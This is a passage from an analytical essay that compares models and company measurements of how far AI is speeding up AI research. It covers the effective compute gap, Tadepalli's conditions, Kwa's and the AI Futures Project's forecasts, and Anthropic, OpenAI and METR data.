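| Length of a training run | About three months, perhaps less with a larger share of chips* | About three months, or longer if feedback is slow* | About three months, or longer if feedback is slow* |

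## Whether AI speeds up its own development before full automation

If AI speeds up AI research only once it can do all of that research, AI-driven software progress cannot shorten the approach to full automation. Developers must then close the effective compute gap with more people, money and chips, and a wider gap takes proportionally longer to close. If AI helps earlier, full automation arrives sooner. In Davidson's 2023 simulations, this help shortened the approach by a factor of about 2.5.

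But a shorter approach can still depend on the compute requirement. The table compares a narrow and a wide gap, assuming that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year without AI's help.

| How AI's help arrives | Gap of four orders of magnitude | Gap of eight orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None until full automation | 4 years | 8 years |
| The speed-up rises steadily from 1 to 10 times across the gap | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
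| Each order of magnitude takes 80% as long as the one before | 3 years | 4.2 years |

In the middle row, AI's help depends on the share of the gap developers have crossed. It cuts both times by about 60%, so the wider gap still takes twice as long. In the last row, each gain speeds up the next, and doubling the gap adds only about 40% to the time. Early help therefore shortens the time to full automation in both cases, but it makes that time less dependent on the compute requirement only when each gain speeds up the next.

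### A loop with people still in it

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that AI does all AI research. Tadepalli derives the condition for the loop when people always do some of the tasks. In this model, the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, while better software raises both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the work it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

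If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the work it could already do, and progress waits for people to finish the rest. Capability alone is not enough either, since it adds no AI labour. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour]

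Here σ measures how far extra work on one research task can make up for too little on another. It determines how much AI can add before it does everything. Even with unlimited compute, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research output by at most

1/(1 − x)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6, within the range of 1 to 3 that Davidson used. The table compares this baseline with the strictest case, in which σ is 0 and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another.

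| Share of research tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli pooled four measures of software progress. The main one is the fall in the compute needed to run an AI that achieves a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The pooled growth rate is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading developers grew at a rate of 0.86, so the estimated returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

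The capability returns depend on the time horizon, METR's measure of the longest task that AI completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

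The 1.31 describes how work is spread across short and long tasks, 0.46 is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon, and 0.39 is 1 − σ.

Both estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency returns is only slightly above. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only cover the published evidence. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

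The result for efficiency also depends on counting only staff as research input. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which include research compute, total inputs grow at about 1.15. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives 0.8, so the loop fades.

In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never does all the research, which removes one objection to an early loop. But the two conditions describe long-run growth, not how strong the loop is when AI does a quarter or half of the work. They also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments.

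### How long the last half of the work takes

Tadepalli's figures also imply that AI would go from doing half of research work to doing 99% in about a year and a half. The human share must shrink 50-fold, which takes about 4.3 doublings of the time horizon at 131 days each. The same change would take about 3.4 years if compute stopped growing and software continued to improve at its recent pace. These are inferences from the paper's inputs, and they depend heavily on how well METR's tasks represent real research. The first estimate rises to almost four years with Tadepalli's lowest value for the spread of task lengths.

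METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, gives a slower approach. Kwa built it as a plainer alternative to the AI Futures Model, with eight inputs instead of 33, and made several assumptions deliberately conservative. AI never automates all research, and no task can make up for another. The share f that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Research output is

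(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and the exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much each contributes.

Kwa's estimates imply that early help from AI is useful but modest. Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so automating 99% of research tasks multiplies labour by 100 but research output by only about 2.6 if compute stays the same.

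Kwa assumes that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times more effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes three to eight orders of magnitude more. At the model's starting growth rates, fivefold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Growth in compute supplies much of that increase. The date of 99% automation is most sensitive to how steeply returns diminish and how much effective compute each step of automation takes. The second factor is close to Davidson's effective compute gap, so in this model the gap still strongly affects how long the approach to full automation takes, even though AI helps with research throughout.

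### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure whether the loop can already sustain itself, which neither model does. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

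returns to research × research productivity gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of software progress > 1

They assume that the returns to research are 1 and that better software has the same effect as more compute. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. The productivity gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

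Gaining one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient. With returns of 1, each 15% improvement also raises the research effort needed to keep up the pace by 15%. A model that scores one point higher supplies that extra effort if it makes research 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

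For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives

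ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point, which is well short of 15%.

Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The threshold is inversely proportional to the returns to research. If software improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. If software improves only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42%.

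The next table varies the other side of the comparison. The first row is their estimate, and the others apply the same formula.

| Assumption about AI's help | Productivity gained per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% |
| Twofold gain, spread evenly | 4% |
| Fourfold gain in labour, which makes up a third of research input | 3% |
| Fourfold gain, all of it over the last eight points | 17% |

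The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score is used in the calculation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the figure. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research in which people misjudged their own gains. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that development could accelerate greatly before full automation.

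An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In the table's last row, the loop has already crossed the threshold. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that current gains fall short but newer systems are probably getting close. Their reading of the trend is reasonable, but the data are too weak to show how close those systems are.

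### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Project model from December 2025 divides the last part of the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a project's entire coding staff. In the second, it comes to match the best human researcher in "research taste", which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third runs from there to superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

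The forecasters derive the compute requirement from METR's time horizons. They guess how long a coding task AI must handle before it can replace human coders, then extend the trend to estimate how much effective compute that takes. They allow for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR's note on the simpler model, varying that last assumption alone can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

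AI's early help has a smaller effect on the date. The forecasters' previous model, built for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coding would arrive about five years earlier. They attribute roughly two of those years to overestimating how much AI would speed up research before superhuman coding arrived. The old model left out diminishing returns, and it assumed larger early speed-ups, partly because of a programming error.

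With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware and the wider economy, and because companies could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. These periods start before AI research is fully automated, so they include the last stretch before full automation as well as the time after it.

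More than half of the simulations take longer than three years. In some, the feedback loop dies out and superintelligence can't be reached until more compute is available. Once AI does all the coding, faster coding adds little because there are too few chips to run experiments, so further acceleration has to come from better research taste. With median settings, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast.

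In the model, an early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff. Among simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027, 35% have a takeoff at least that sharp, twice the share among all simulations.

The link between early automation and fast takeoff in the simulations is weak evidence that the compute requirement drives both. AI Futures Project attributes the link to inputs that make AI more helpful both before and after coding is automated, and to a correlation the forecasters assumed between progress in coding and progress in research taste. So a simulation can have early automation and a fast takeoff because AI is good at research, whatever the compute requirement. The published results do not separate the effect of the requirement from these other causes.

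Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, doubts the relation and suggests that it might run the other way. If full automation comes late, a vast amount of compute will have accumulated, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently, leaving so much to improve that takeoff could be extremely fast. This is the same argument that a high compute requirement means more AI workers and more room for better software, but the model's results do not support it.

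### What companies have measured

Since these models differ on how much AI helps before full automation, direct measurements from AI companies are valuable. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic produced these figures by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it.

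If this counts as automation, Anthropic has passed the 20% mark from which Davidson measures takeoff for research tasks. But that mark covered research on chips as well as software, and Anthropic rated its own work without publishing the list of tasks or their individual ratings. The speed-up could also be small. Under the limits in the earlier table, automating 26% of tasks makes research labour at most 1.4 to 2.2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that staff reported. AI also helps people with the other 74% of tasks, which could account for part of the difference.

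Code output has grown faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. One reader, discussing Kwa's attempt to infer researchers' productivity from such figures, pointed out that if engineers once spent half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code still needs as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their useful output. An eightfold rise then suggests that each line needs less of the other work, or that much of the extra code is worth less. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

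OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, but an agent can run for eight hours without achieving anything.

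OpenAI's data also show that its agents still rely on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown, which may explain part of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

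An incident at OpenAI suggests that compute may already be scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers used about 85% of the freed chips for experiments on other models. They evidently had other experiments worth running. This doesn't show how much those experiments contributed, since a company would rather use expensive chips for something than leave them idle.

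AI could make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human researchers at making AI research decisions. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

AI Futures Project treats research taste as the skill that AI masters after coding, so this result makes a long delay between the two less likely. But Chan and colleagues say the finding is only about judging which next steps are worth taking, and only in some situations. This is narrower than setting a company's research agenda or predicting which ideas will work in the largest training runs, where a wrong choice wastes far more resources. The win rate also doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save.

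### Whether overall progress has sped up

All these figures describe parts of the research process. Converting them into faster AI progress requires a further assumption, and estimates of it differ widely. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's essay estimates that doubling the pace would require only about a fivefold gain, if productivity means how fast each person works.

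METR tried to measure the overall pace directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

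The estimated size of the change depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. The tests mostly use tasks with clear answers, so AI may have improved less at messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

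Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the speed-up in late 2025 is in addition to that one. But the 2024 speed-up shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably also contributed to the later one.

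Even so, METR's result is the best evidence that AI is shortening the approach to full automation. ECI scores have risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If that still holds, doubling the pace of progress halves the time needed to cross the remaining gap, while a pace 1.4 times as fast cuts it by almost 30%. These proportions are the same for a wide gap as for a narrow one, as in the middle row of this section's first table. Takeoff speed would depend less on the compute requirement only if AI's own improvements kept raising the pace. One year of faster progress cannot show that, especially while the company's staff and compute are growing too.
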